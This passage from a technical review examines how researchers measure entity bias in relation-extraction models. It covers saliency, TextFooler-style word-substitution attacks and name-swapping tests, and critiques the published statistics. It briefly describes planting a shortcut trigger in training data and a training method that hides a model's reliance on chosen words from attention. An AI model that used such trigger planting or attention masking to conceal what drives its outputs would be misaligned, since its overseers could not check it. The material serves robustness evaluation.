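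The paper shows three sentences that the original model got wrong and the new one got right. In the protein example, the largest weights fall on the word "activates" and on the placeholders for the proteins. The paper also averages the weights of words close to the entities across each dataset. Most words in the top-ten lists were trigger words, which express the relation, such as forms of "interact", "bind" and "inhibit", but the lists also included "human" and "novel". For six trigger words, the weights were much larger in sentences that stated a relation than in those that did not.

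This is decent evidence that the added layer picks out relational words. It can't show whether the model relies on names, because Su and Vijay-Shanker replaced every name with a placeholder such as "protein" or "drug". The attention to placeholders must reflect their position, their type or the context encoded in their representations.

In *Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2021) show that a model's attention weights can look right while the model is wrong. They trained BERT on SemEval-2010 Task 8 and examined a sentence about a train crash "caused by" a terrorist attack. In the ninth layer, the classification token attended mostly to "caused", the word a person would choose.

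Yet when Lyu and colleagues swapped the first and second entity markers throughout the test set, which should reverse every relation, the model's macro-F1 fell from 81.3 to 7.7. It classified both the original and the swapped version correctly for only 3.3% of sentences. The model had learned that the word "caused" signals a causal relation, but it hardly used the markers to determine which entity was the cause. After training on both versions of each sentence, it scored about 88 on each test set, and its attention in the example went to an entity marker as well as to "caused". Here, attention to an entity position increased as the model got better at interpreting the sentence, so a high attention share is not by itself evidence of bias.

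*Improving Distantly-Supervised Relation Extraction through BERT-based Label & Instance Embeddings* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2021) presents two sentences in which an entity's type gets more weight than its name. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that BERT takes mostly type information from a mention. In the first sentence, about the birth of LeBron James's son, the words "girlfriend" and "son" and the repeated surname also get high weights. However, two sentences are limited evidence, and the model computes these weights by comparing each token with a vector derived from the two entities, so its design favours certain tokens.

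None of these three papers adds up attention over a test set to compare entity words with context. The ratio of the two would still need a baseline. For example, it could be compared between sentences where the model wrongly relies on the names and similar sentences where it does not.

### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Let x_i be the input vector of token i, and f_c(x) the model's score for relation c. The simplest measure is the length of the gradient,

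‖∇_i f_c(x)‖

where ∇_i means the gradient with respect to x_i. Bastings and Filippova call this sensitivity, since it indicates how strongly the score would react to a small change in the token. Saliency is the token's contribution to the actual score. One estimate of it multiplies the gradient by the input vector:

∇_i f_c(x) · x_i

Both measures fail when the output has levelled off. For example, an output might rise with its input until it reaches 1 and then stay there. At an input of 3, the gradient is zero, so the input appears irrelevant, although the output would be 0 without it. A confident classifier can behave similarly.

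Integrated gradients solve this problem by starting from a baseline b, such as vectors of zeros, and moving to the real input in m small steps:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_i f_c(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 after that. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1, which is the full contribution. With enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the sentence and the baseline. A researcher could therefore calculate the entity words' share of that difference and divide it by their share of the sentence, as with attention. But some scores are negative, so the entity words' share of the difference can fall below zero or exceed one.

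Occlusion, a simpler alternative, sets one word's vector to zero and records the drop in the score. Word-substitution attacks often rank words similarly, by deleting them. Like the masking tests, occlusion gives the model unfamiliar inputs. Integrated gradients also have this problem, because the points between a zero baseline and a real sentence are not sentences.

The baseline is probably the most important choice when measuring entity bias. With a zero baseline, the score for "Seattle" measures the word's contribution compared with nothing, so it includes the effect of its type (city), which may be fair evidence. Using another city's name as the baseline for that position would come closer to measuring what the particular name adds.

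Saliency methods also score each word separately. "Born" may matter only because a person and a city surround it, and one score per word can't show that dependence. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge this limit and note that researchers have found some saliency methods unreliable.

### Saliency and the words that attacks change

The team that ran the 2020 masking experiments later applied integrated gradients to relation extraction in *Normal vs. Adversarial* (Li, Chen et al., 2021). They ran three word-substitution attacks, which search for small changes that make a model's prediction wrong, against BERT and the *Matching the Blanks* model on Wiki80 and TACRED. The attacks could not change the entity mentions. The most successful attack, TextFooler, changed 48.5% of BERT's correct predictions on Wiki80 and 35.2% on TACRED.

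Li and colleagues then found that 83% to 92% of the successful attacks on Wiki80, and 63% to 79% of those on TACRED, had changed at least one of the three context words with the highest saliency.

These figures partly reflect chance and how the attacks choose words. The attacks changed about four to seven words per sentence on average. If an attack changed five of 30 context words at random, it would change at least one of the top three 43% of the time. The attacks also choose words using gradients or changes in the model's output, so some agreement with a gradient-based score is expected. Saliency and the attacks' choices are probably linked, since more salient words were more likely to change, but most of the changed words had low saliency.

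In one successful attack, the original sentence says that Mia Farrow "had" the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon give her a new look, and its label is no_relation. When the attack replaced "had" with "birth", the model predicted that Sassoon was Farrow's parent. The new sentence is ungrammatical and does not state that relation, but "birth" often occurs with the parent label in the training data. Li and colleagues found such an association in 58% of the 3,868 successful attacks they examined from one setting. Unfamiliar words were another likely cause of the model's errors, since 40% to 55% of the altered sentences contained a word absent from the training set.

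These results concern only context words, because the attacks did not change the names and the saliency comparison excluded them. They show that context can supply shortcuts too, so a model that ignored names completely could still be matching single words to labels.

### Checking a saliency method

One way to judge an attribution method is to compare the words it selects with words that people have marked as evidence. Such marks can also be used to train an attribution method. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains a small network to score each token's importance from the attention between that token and the classification token in BERT's last layer. Attention in both directions across 12 heads gives the network 24 numbers per token. The network is trained on words marked as the reasons for a label, by people in one dataset and by a language model in the other two.

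Mihaila trained the network on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 for agreement with human marks.

| Method | Film review sentiment | Grammatical acceptability | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Best of the older methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
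| Mihaila's network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The network beat all the older methods, none of which did better than random choice on grammatical acceptability. Attention from the classification token to the words was much more useful than the reverse for film reviews (0.397 against 0.269), but slightly less useful for hate speech.

However, high agreement with people measures plausibility, and it could be harmful in a test for entity bias. A network trained to find what people regard as evidence may highlight "born" when BERT actually used "Seattle". Mihaila also trained and tested the network only on examples that BERT classified correctly, which leaves out the errors where a misleading name would be easiest to detect. The table does not show that raw attention is more faithful than integrated gradients, because a method that faithfully exposed a shortcut would score lower for doing so.

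Planting a shortcut gives a better test, because the researcher then knows which cue the model should have learned. Suppose a researcher takes several hundred training sentences that link a person to a city, gives all the people the same rare surname, and labels every sentence as city of residence, regardless of the relation it states. After training, the researcher puts that surname into sentences about where people were born. If the model predicts residence for these sentences but birthplace when they contain other surnames, the planted name caused the errors. A sound saliency method should give the surname the highest score in those sentences, but not when it is applied to a second model trained without the planted examples.

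Related experiments suggest that attention can fail such a test in two ways. Bastings and Filippova describe a training method by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that reduces the attention on chosen words even though the model demonstrably relies on them. Bibal and colleagues report an analysis by Bai and colleagues (2021) of how models can give high attention to uninformative words. If someone adds the same few random letters to every document, a model may give some of them high weights although they reveal almost nothing about the label.

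If a method fails to find a planted surname, there is good reason to distrust it. Finding the surname is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because a single rare word that always predicts one label is easy to detect. Natural entity bias may come from a pair of names, from their types or from facts learned in pretraining, and it may affect only some predictions. A high saliency score for a name is therefore best treated as a reason to test whether changing the name changes the prediction.

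## Counting which words adversarial attacks change

Researchers designed word-substitution attacks to test how robust a classifier is. If an attack can change both names and context, the words it changes may also show what the classifier relies on. For example, if an attack can make a model fail on "Bill was born in Seattle" only by changing "Seattle", the model probably relies on that word.

In *READ*, Li, Hogan and Shang (2024) applied this idea to relation extraction because masking experiments don't show whether a model relies more on names or on context when it has both. An attack starts from the whole sentence, so it might show this.

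Li, Hogan and Shang give the example "Miettinen hired for WPS champ Sky Blue", in which the marked entities are Miettinen and Sky Blue, a soccer club. The model correctly predicted Employee-Of. When the attack replaced "Sky" with "Jeez", the model predicted No-Relation. The researchers conclude that "Sky" was crucial to the prediction.

A person would still understand that a team with an odd name had hired Miettinen, so the error is real. The model may have memorized Sky Blue from its training data, which would be entity bias. Or it may have failed to recognize "Jeez Blue" as an organization, and an entity's type is often fair evidence for a relation.

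The paper says the example comes from SemEval-2010 Task 8, but that can't be right, because that dataset has no named entities and neither label is on the list Hendrickx and colleagues give. The example more likely comes from Re-TACRED.

### How TextFooler works

The study's main attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) developed in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for text classification and language inference. It is a black-box attack, meaning it has access to the model's scores for the sentences it submits but not to the model's weights.

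TextFooler first ranks the words by how much the model's output changes when it deletes each one. Let X be the sentence, X∖w the sentence without word w, and F_Y the model's score for the correct label Y. The importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the prediction to some other label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's score:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

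Suppose a model gives city_of_birth a score of 0.90 for "Bill was born in Seattle". Deleting "born" lowers the score to 0.60 but leaves the prediction the same, so the importance of "born" is 0.30. Deleting "Seattle" lowers the score to 0.20 and raises no_relation from 0.05 to 0.70, so the importance of "Seattle" is 0.70 + 0.65 = 1.35. TextFooler would try to change "Seattle" first.

Next, it drops stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. It then works down the ranking. For each word, it does the following:

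1. It finds up to 50 near neighbours of the word in a set of word vectors built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
2. It keeps the candidates that have the same part of speech as the original.
3. It puts each candidate into the sentence and keeps those for which the new sentence is similar enough to the old one. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, supplies the similarity score.
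4. If any remaining candidate makes the prediction wrong, it chooses the one that gives the most similar sentence, and the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words.

The ranking finds words that affect the model's predictions. On a set of film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues made it choose words at random and change the same share of each text, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. They found similar gaps for news topics and language inference. These gaps are the best reason to take the words an attack chooses seriously as evidence about a model.

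The ranking has a weakness when the word is an entity mention, though. Deleting "Seattle" removes both the name and its type, and presumably leaves nothing between the two object markers. The model's score could fall sharply because the question no longer makes sense. This problem is worst for single-word mentions, and it means the earlier objection to masking still partly applies to the attack.

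### Three other attacks

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words in the same way but gets its replacements from BERT. It hides the word and uses BERT to fill the gap, so the candidates fit the sentence but may change its meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may produce "bad" in place of "good", and BAE relies on the Universal Sentence Encoder to filter out such candidates. The original BAE can also insert words, but the version in TextAttack, the software package that Li, Hogan and Shang used, only replaces them.

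The difference matters for names because if BAE hides "Seattle" in "Bill was born in Seattle", BERT will probably suggest other cities, whereas TextFooler looks for synonyms, which "Seattle" doesn't have.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mostly misspells words. It can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with a similar-looking one or one next to it on the keyboard, or replace the word with one of its five nearest neighbours. It tries all five edits and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. Human readers correctly recognized 94.9% of the altered texts. A reader can still recognize "Seatlte" as Seattle, so the true relation stays the same, but a model may no longer recognize the name or its type.

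Projected gradient descent, or PGD, doesn't change words at all. It adds a small perturbation δ to the word vectors and uses the model's gradients to make the loss L, a measure of the model's error, as large as possible:

δ_(t+1) = Π[δ_t + α · g_t / ‖g_t‖]

Here g_t is the gradient of L with respect to δ at step t, and α is the step size. The operation Π shrinks the perturbation whenever its length exceeds a fixed limit. PGD is a white-box attack because it needs gradients. It does not produce a list of changed words to count, but a researcher could compare the size of the perturbation at entity words with its size at context words.

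### The attack study

Li, Hogan and Shang attacked two encoders, ERICA (2021) and FineCL (2022). Both had extra pretraining for relation extraction that taught them to give similar vectors to related examples and dissimilar vectors to unrelated ones. The attacks used 1,000 randomly chosen test examples from each of three datasets, SemEval-2010 Task 8, Re-TACRED and Wiki80.

To define their measures, let C_i be the set of words that the attack changed in example i, E_i the set of entity words, n_i the number of words in the sentence, and N the number of attacked examples. Then

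Entity Freq = (number of examples in which C_i includes a word from E_i) / N

Entity Ratio = Σ |C_i ∩ E_i| / Σ |C_i|

Entity % = (1/N) · Σ |E_i| / n_i

Entity attack success = (changed entities in successful attacks) / (changed entities in all attacks)

Context attack success is calculated the same way, with context in place of entities. If a ten-word sentence has two entity words, and an attack changes one of them and three other words, the example counts towards Entity Freq. It adds one entity word out of four changed words to Entity Ratio. Entity words make up 20% of the sentence, and this figure goes into the average that gives Entity %.

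The table shows the results for TextFooler, in percent. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test examples that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Entity % | Entity Ratio | Entity Freq | Attack success, entity | Attack success, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineCL, SemEval | 92.7 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 38.0 | 77.1 | 68.5 | 62.3 |
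| FineCL, Re-TACRED | 90.1 | 27.6 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 52.6 | 44.2 | 33.9 |
| FineCL, Wiki80 | 96.1 | 8.5 | 17.4 | 36.4 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| ERICA, SemEval | 93.3 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 72.7 | 86.0 | 81.8 |
| ERICA, Re-TACRED | 89.5 | 25.2 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 45.5 |
| ERICA, Wiki80 | 96.1 | 12.1 | 17.4 | 31.6 | 85.3 | 79.5 | 71.6 |

Entity Freq is high, and Entity Ratio exceeds Entity % in every case. Li, Hogan and Shang conclude from this that current models "rely more on entities to make predictions". They take the higher attack success for entities as evidence that this reliance makes the models generalize badly. A later section covers the training method they propose as a remedy.

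The results for ERICA have the same pattern, so the finding isn't specific to one model. But both models went through the same attack and calculations, so any flaw in these would affect both sets of results.

The paper gives FineCL's accuracy under attack on SemEval as 18.1% in one place and 15.9% in another, with the same average number of queries to the model, so one figure is probably a mistake. On Wiki80, FineCL's accuracy is 96.1% on the sample for the attack but 91.6% on the full test set. That gap is about five times the standard error for 1,000 random examples, so the sample may not be representative.

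Low accuracy under attack shows that these models are fragile, but it is weak evidence of whether they use the context in the sentence. A model that always answered no_relation would score about 63% on Re-TACRED both before and after any attack, because no replacement could change its answer.

### How much would happen by chance

An attack that chose words at random would also change some entity words. Entity % is meant to be the baseline for Entity Ratio, and dividing Entity Ratio by Entity % gives the enrichment. For FineCL, the enrichment is 3.2 on SemEval, 1.4 on Re-TACRED and 2.1 on Wiki80. For ERICA, it is 2.6, 1.5 and 1.8, respectively.

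The attack changes entity words more often than expected from their share of the sentence, but on Re-TACRED the excess is small. Re-TACRED is the dataset most relevant to entity bias, since it has real names and a large no_relation class.

Entity % is a slightly wrong baseline for Entity Ratio because it averages the share of entity words over sentences, whereas Entity Ratio pools the changed words from all sentences. Suppose one sentence has two entity words out of ten and another has two out of forty. The average share is 12.5%, but only 8% of the words are entity words. If an attack changed the same fraction of each sentence at random, Entity Ratio would be 8%. Long sentences probably have a lower share of entity words in the real datasets too. If so, the published figures understate how over-represented entity words are among the changed words.

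### Words that TextFooler can't change

Stop words have the opposite effect, which is probably larger. TextAttack's version of TextFooler leaves a list of stop words unchanged, including "of", "by", "for", "from", "in", "is" and "was". Some of these often express relations. In "Bill is from Seattle", TextFooler may change only "Bill" and "Seattle". Even if a model relied entirely on "from" to predict the relation, the attack could change only entity words.

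A fair baseline would therefore be the share of entity words among the words that the attack is allowed to change. If p is Entity % as a fraction and the list rules out a fraction s of the context words, that share is

p′ = p / [p + (1 − s)(1 − p)]

Li, Hogan and Shang don't report s. If s were, for example, one half, p′ on Re-TACRED would be 0.092 / (0.092 + 0.454), or 16.8%. FineCL's Entity Ratio of 12.7% is below this, so the attack would have changed entity words *less* often than chance.

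| | SemEval | Re-TACRED | Wiki80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineCL, enrichment as published | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| FineCL, if half the context words are off limits | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ERICA, enrichment as published | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| ERICA, if half the context words are off limits | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Share of context off limits at which FineCL's enrichment is 1 | 78% | 30% | 63% |

The last row doesn't depend on the guess that stop words make up half of the context. The enrichment on Re-TACRED disappears if they make up just 30%, which is quite likely in ordinary English. On SemEval, they would have to make up 78% for it to disappear.

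TextFooler can't change some entity mentions either. Stoica and colleagues give the Re-TACRED sentence "Holly shows off a few pieces of her jewelry line here", in which the marked entities are "Holly" and "her". TextFooler can't change "her", "off", "a", "of" or "here". Entity words make up two of the sentence's eleven words and one of the six that the attack may change, so the baseline for this sentence only falls from 18% to 17%. Stoica and colleagues say that sentences like this, where a pronoun and another mention refer to the same person, account for nearly 10% of TACRED. If the list excluded a fifth of the entity words and half the context words, the enrichment for FineCL on Re-TACRED would be about 0.9.

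The attack may also fail to find an acceptable replacement for a rare surname, a date or a web address, all of which occur as entities in Re-TACRED, so a model could depend heavily on such a word without the attack changing it. The low enrichment on Re-TACRED is therefore weak evidence that the models rely on names, but it isn't evidence that they ignore them.

### How many words did the attack change?

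Entity Freq needs a different baseline, because an attack that changes many words is likely to hit an entity word sooner or later. If the attack changes k words at random and each has probability p of being an entity word, then

Entity Freq ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^k

With Entity % as p, random changes would produce Re-TACRED's 52.6% if k, the number of changed words, were 7 or 8, SemEval's 77.1% if k were 11 or 12, and Wiki80's 90.7% if k were 12 or 13. The formula is approximate because it allows the same word to be picked twice, which makes the chance levels slightly too low, and ignores variation in k between sentences, which makes them slightly too high.

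The paper doesn't report k, but its other figures put limits on the average. Multiplying Entity Ratio by the average k gives the average number of changed entity words per example. This can't be lower than Entity Freq, because every example that counts towards Entity Freq has at least one changed entity word. So, provided that both measures cover the same examples,

average k ≥ Entity Freq / Entity Ratio

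For FineCL, the minimum is 2.0 words on SemEval, 4.1 on Re-TACRED and 2.5 on Wiki80.

On SemEval, the average k also has a maximum. Hendrickx and colleagues say that the marked arguments usually span a single word, so an example rarely has more than two entity words to change, and the average k is at most about 4.1. Four random changes would hit an entity word in about 40% of sentences, or in 60% to 70% if half the context words could not be changed. The observed 77.1% is higher than either, so the attack on SemEval changes entity words more often than random changes would.

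On Re-TACRED, four random changes with half the context off limits would give 52%, almost exactly the reported figure. Without any allowance for stop words, seven or eight changes would be needed. Even that many would not be unusual, since Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT changed 22% of the words in news texts averaging 43 words, or about nine words each.

The Wiki80 result is less clear. If half the context could not be changed, six or seven random changes would give roughly 90%. In the 2021 saliency study described earlier, attacks changed an average of about four to seven words on Wiki80 and TACRED, though they could not change the names.

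The evidence is therefore strongest on SemEval, the dataset that is least informative about names because its entity words are common nouns. A model that is sensitive to a word such as "basket" may be using the word's meaning.

### What the attack success figures count

Li, Hogan and Shang's third piece of evidence is that attack success is 4 to 11 points higher for entities than for context. The other results don't fit the natural reading of the entity figure, which is that it gives the success rate of attacks involving an entity.

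The 68.5% entity attack success on SemEval conflicts with the accuracy figures if it is read as a share of examples. TextFooler lowered FineCL's accuracy from 92.7% to 18.1%, so it failed on 19.5% of the examples that the model had originally classified correctly. If the 68.5% were a share of examples, 31.5% of the attacks that changed an entity word would have failed. These were 77.1% of all attacks, so the overall failure rate would have been at least 24%. The figures for Wiki80 conflict in the same way.

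The measure probably counts changed words or mentions instead of examples. If so, TextFooler's search procedure could produce the gap, because a successful attack stops early, while a failed one continues through the rest of the ranking and changes many more words, most of them context words.

Suppose TextFooler attacks two sentences and ranks an entity word first in both. The first attack succeeds after changing that word and one context word. The second fails after changing the entity word and five context words. Attack success is then 1/2 for entity words and 1/6 for context words. The difference comes entirely from the extra context words in the failed attack, so it doesn't show that changing a name is more likely to fool the model than changing a context word.

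If entity words tend to rank high, higher attack success for entities is almost guaranteed. The higher success is then largely the same finding as a high Entity Ratio and adds little independent support.

### Reliance per word and in total

Even if the enrichments are accurate, they measure reliance *per word*. FineCL's Entity Ratio implies that the attack was 4.5 times as likely to change a given entity word as a given context word on SemEval, 1.4 times as likely on Re-TACRED, and 2.7 times as likely on Wiki80.

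But there are far more context words than entity words. Context words made up 62% of the changed words on SemEval, 87% on Re-TACRED and 64% on Wiki80. If every changed word counted equally as evidence of reliance, these models would rely more in total on context than on entities. Li, Hogan and Shang's conclusion doesn't distinguish between reliance per word and total reliance.

Neither sense has an obvious correct value. Many context words, such as the name of a newspaper or the day of the week, have nothing to do with the relation, while the two mentions always matter because the question is about them. Even a model that interpreted every sentence correctly would therefore probably show an enrichment above 1. A better comparison would be with a model known to make little use of particular names, such as one trained with placeholders, although the attack would then need a way to handle those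 placeholders.

A count of changed words also treats all changes equally, however much each one affected the prediction. TextFooler keeps a replacement even if it lowers the correct label's score only slightly. If it replaces a surname, lowering the score by 0.01, and then replaces "born", making the prediction wrong, Entity Ratio for that example is 50%. The example also counts fully towards Entity Freq.

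### Replacements that aren't synonyms

The method assumes that the replacement leaves the right answer unchanged. This assumption often fails even for ordinary words, and when it does, a changed prediction may be correct.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest candidate replacements for words that TextFooler had changed in news texts. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 candidates per word were synonyms in the sense the text required. Another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, 1.55 were different forms of the same word, and 27.22 were none of these. When BERT supplied the candidates, an average of 0.08 or 0.14 were true synonyms, depending on whether the original word was hidden from BERT. These counts rely on WordNet, a dictionary database, and may miss some acceptable replacements, but most of the unclassified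 candidates in the paper's examples are unrelated words.

The attack's filters for removing bad candidates are loose. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum similarity between the old and new word, but TextAttack uses 0.5 because its developers found that the released code did. TextAttack's version also skips the sentence-similarity check when the text has fewer than 15 words. "Miettinen hired for WPS champ Sky Blue" has seven, so if TextFooler or BAE produced "Jeez Blue" with TextAttack's default settings, TextAttack did not compare the new sentence with the old one.

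People disagree about how often TextFooler preserves meaning, partly because researchers ask them different questions. Jin and colleagues asked whether the changed sentence was similar to the original and got an average score of 0.91 out of 1 on film reviews. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that two sentences can seem similar just because they share most of their words. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler, which in one case changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, averaged 3.28, below the 4 they propose as a minimum.

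Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar checker, which cut TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Some valid attacks remained, including one that changed a prediction by replacing "film" with "films", but most of the original successes depended on replacements that people would not accept.

Names make the problem worse because they rarely have synonyms. In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changes "melrose place" to "melrose spot". "Spot" is a valid synonym for the ordinary word "place", but the result is no longer the same name. "Jeez Blue" is a similar case. Such a change tests whether a model can handle a strange name, and a model could fail that test without having learned anything about the original name.

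Other changes alter the true relation. If an attack replaced "Seattle" with "Washington", the correct label for Bill's birthplace might change from city of birth to state of birth. Changing context words can also alter the relation. Replacing "born" with "raised" turns a birthplace into a place of residence, so a model should change its answer.

The published figures don't show whether invalid changes are more common among entity words or context words. Entity Ratio overstates the reliance on names if they are more common among entity words, and understates it if the reverse is true.

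### The result depends on the attack

Li, Hogan and Shang also report targeting figures for BAE on Wiki80, where FineCL's Entity Ratio was 51.1%, compared with 36.4% under TextFooler. The model and dataset were the same, so the 15-point difference must come from the attacks. Entity Freq was nearly equal, at 89.0% under BAE and 90.7% under TextFooler.

One possible reason is that BAE finds usable replacements for names more easily, since BERT can suggest other names. BAE's stricter similarity threshold may also rule out more changes to the context. Whatever the reason, neither figure can be treated as the definitive share of the model's reliance that falls on entities.

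The attacks also disagree about which model is more robust. These are the accuracies under attack, in percent, with the lower of the two published figures for FineCL on SemEval under TextFooler:

| Model and dataset | PGD | TextBugger | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineCL, SemEval | 42.2 | 39.2 | 30.5 | 15.9 |
| ERICA, SemEval | 46.1 | 38.1 | 25.3 | 9.1 |
| FineCL, Re-TACRED | 56.4 | 31.7 | 41.4 | 27.6 |
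| ERICA, Re-TACRED | 56.8 | 27.0 | 37.2 | 25.2 |
| FineCL, Wiki80 | 58.7 | 26.3 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| ERICA, Wiki80 | 68.0 | 27.7 | 15.7 | 12.1 |

On Wiki80, FineCL does much better than ERICA under BAE but slightly worse under the other three attacks.

TextFooler lowers accuracy the most in every row. Li, Hogan and Shang infer that relation extraction models are particularly sensitive to synonyms, but TextFooler may simply have looser constraints. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly because their constraints differ. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked people to label the sentiment of attacked reviews from three datasets. The labels matched the originals for 79% to 83% of TextFooler's texts and 84% to 85% of BAE's, compared with 90% to 96% for unaltered reviews. Some of TextFooler's extra successes may therefore be cases where the right answer became unclear.

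### What to report

Most of these problems have practical solutions, several of which only require researchers to save more of the attack software's output. A study that uses changed words to measure reliance on names should include the following.

- **The exact constraints.** These include the stop-word list, the similarity thresholds, the rule for short texts and the treatment of entity markers. They should be the same for every model, and for every attack where possible.

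- **Counts for each sentence.** For every example, the researcher should record the number of changed words k, and the numbers of entity words m and context words c that the attack was allowed to change. The expected number of changed entity words is then k · m / (m + c), and the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − C(c, k) / C(m + c, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two entity words, eight context words and four changes, the attack would change 0.8 entity words on average and hit at least one in two thirds of cases.

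- **A random-order control.** Jin and colleagues' experiment with random word choice is easy to adapt. Running the attack with the ranking switched off, while limiting it to the same number of changes, gives a baseline that respects the stop words and the shortage of replacements for names.

- **Separate results for successes and failures.** TextAttack already distinguishes successful, failed and skipped attacks. A failed attack has tried every word it could, so it will usually have changed an entity word whatever the model relies on. Examples labelled no_relation also need their own figures, because fooling the model there means making it see a relation that is absent.

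- **A human check of the labels.** Annotators should see a sample of the changed sentences without the originals and choose the relation themselves. They should also say whether each changed mention still looks like a name of the same type. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate to account for poor-quality examples. In relation extraction, the equivalent would count only attacks after which the original label is still correct.

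- **A restoration test.** After a successful attack, the researcher puts the original entity words back and leaves the context changes in place, then does the reverse. If restoring only the names corrects the prediction, the attack needed the changes to the names. If restoring only the context corrects it, the attack needed the changes to the context. Both can be true of the same example. This takes two extra queries per example and measures the effect of the changed names directly, which Entity Freq and Entity Ratio can't do.

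## Replacing names with others of the same type

Entity replacement swaps a name for another real name of the same type, which avoids unnatural names such as "Jeez Blue". For example, "Bill was born in Seattle" might become "Maria was born in Chicago", and the relation would still be city_of_birth. A model that relied only on the context and the entity types would predict the same relation for both sentences, so a changed prediction means that the names affected it.

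Swapping names within a type cannot detect whether a model relies on the entity types themselves. A classifier that predicted the religion relation for every pair of a person and a religion would give the same answers after any number of swaps, so a small fall in the score is not evidence that a model uses the context.

### When a swap changes the right answer

Replacing the names preserves the correct label only if the context and entity types establish the relation on their own. For example, if two unrelated names replaced Ruben and Ruben van Assouw in the earlier news sentence, it would read like a disagreement about who the boy was, and alternate_names would no longer clearly be correct.

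Shared surnames cause a similar problem with family relations. In one TACRED sentence from the 2023 study of entity replacement by Wang and colleagues, "Kercher's mother, Arline Kercher" testifies about her daughter's death. The study replaced the two names with Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen. The word "mother" still states the relation, but the surnames no longer match, and the daughter now seems to have a Finnish man's name. LUKE wrongly changed its answer from children to no_relation, but the new sentence is also harder for a person to follow.

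When an entity is a place, the relation label depends on what kind of place it is. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* that telling a city of birth from a country of birth requires knowing the specific location type. TACRED has separate types for cities, states and countries, so replacing a name with another of the same type rarely changes the label in this way.

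Some relations need even finer types. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, point out that the object of the relation "record label" has to be a record label, not just any organization. They look up each entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and replace it with another entity of the same type listed there, such as a boy band with another boy band. If an entity appears under two names, it gets two new ones, so that the document refers back to it in the same way as before. For example, Sony Music and Sony become Matador Records and Matador.

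Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, checked by hand whether labels still hold after names are replaced. They chose replacements that occur in similar relations and contexts, to avoid nonsense such as Obama being born in "Panthera leo", the scientific name for the lion. The relation was still evident from the new text in 45 of 50 randomly chosen cases. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Even a careful procedure seems to invalidate roughly one label in ten, and a perfect reader would appear to fail on those examples.

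### Searching for names that fool the model

ENTRE, a procedure that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces only the names of people and organizations, so it avoids the problem with places. It also does not replace pronouns. The team first removed test examples with wrong entity annotations, such as one that listed Bank of America as a person, which left 12,419 of TACRED's 15,509 test examples. The new names come from a list of 24,933 organizations and 902,007 people, collected from Wikipedia to supplement the names in TACRED.

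ENTRE then works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the test examples and collects those that the model gets right.
2. It replaces the names in those examples with random names of the same type.
3. It repeats both steps, up to 200 times.

LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0, and IRE's fell from 74.6 to 49.3. The paper gives LUKE's relative loss as 44%, but its scores imply 38%. IRE's relative loss is 34%. Part of each loss could come from removing a fifth of the test examples, since the "before" scores are for the full test set.

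Some of the predictions are wrong on any reading. One sentence says that the staffing firm Hollister Inc "lost 20 of its 85 employees". When the name Yoruba Academy replaced Hollister in that sentence, LUKE predicted that 85 was an alternate name of the academy.

### What 200 attempts do to a score

ENTRE keeps changing the names in an example until the model gets it wrong. It doesn't change the names in examples the model got wrong at the start, although a new name might have corrected the prediction. The number of correct predictions can therefore fall but not rise.

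Suppose that each swap has an independent chance q of making a correct prediction wrong. After n swaps, the share of examples that have failed is

1 − (1 − q)^n

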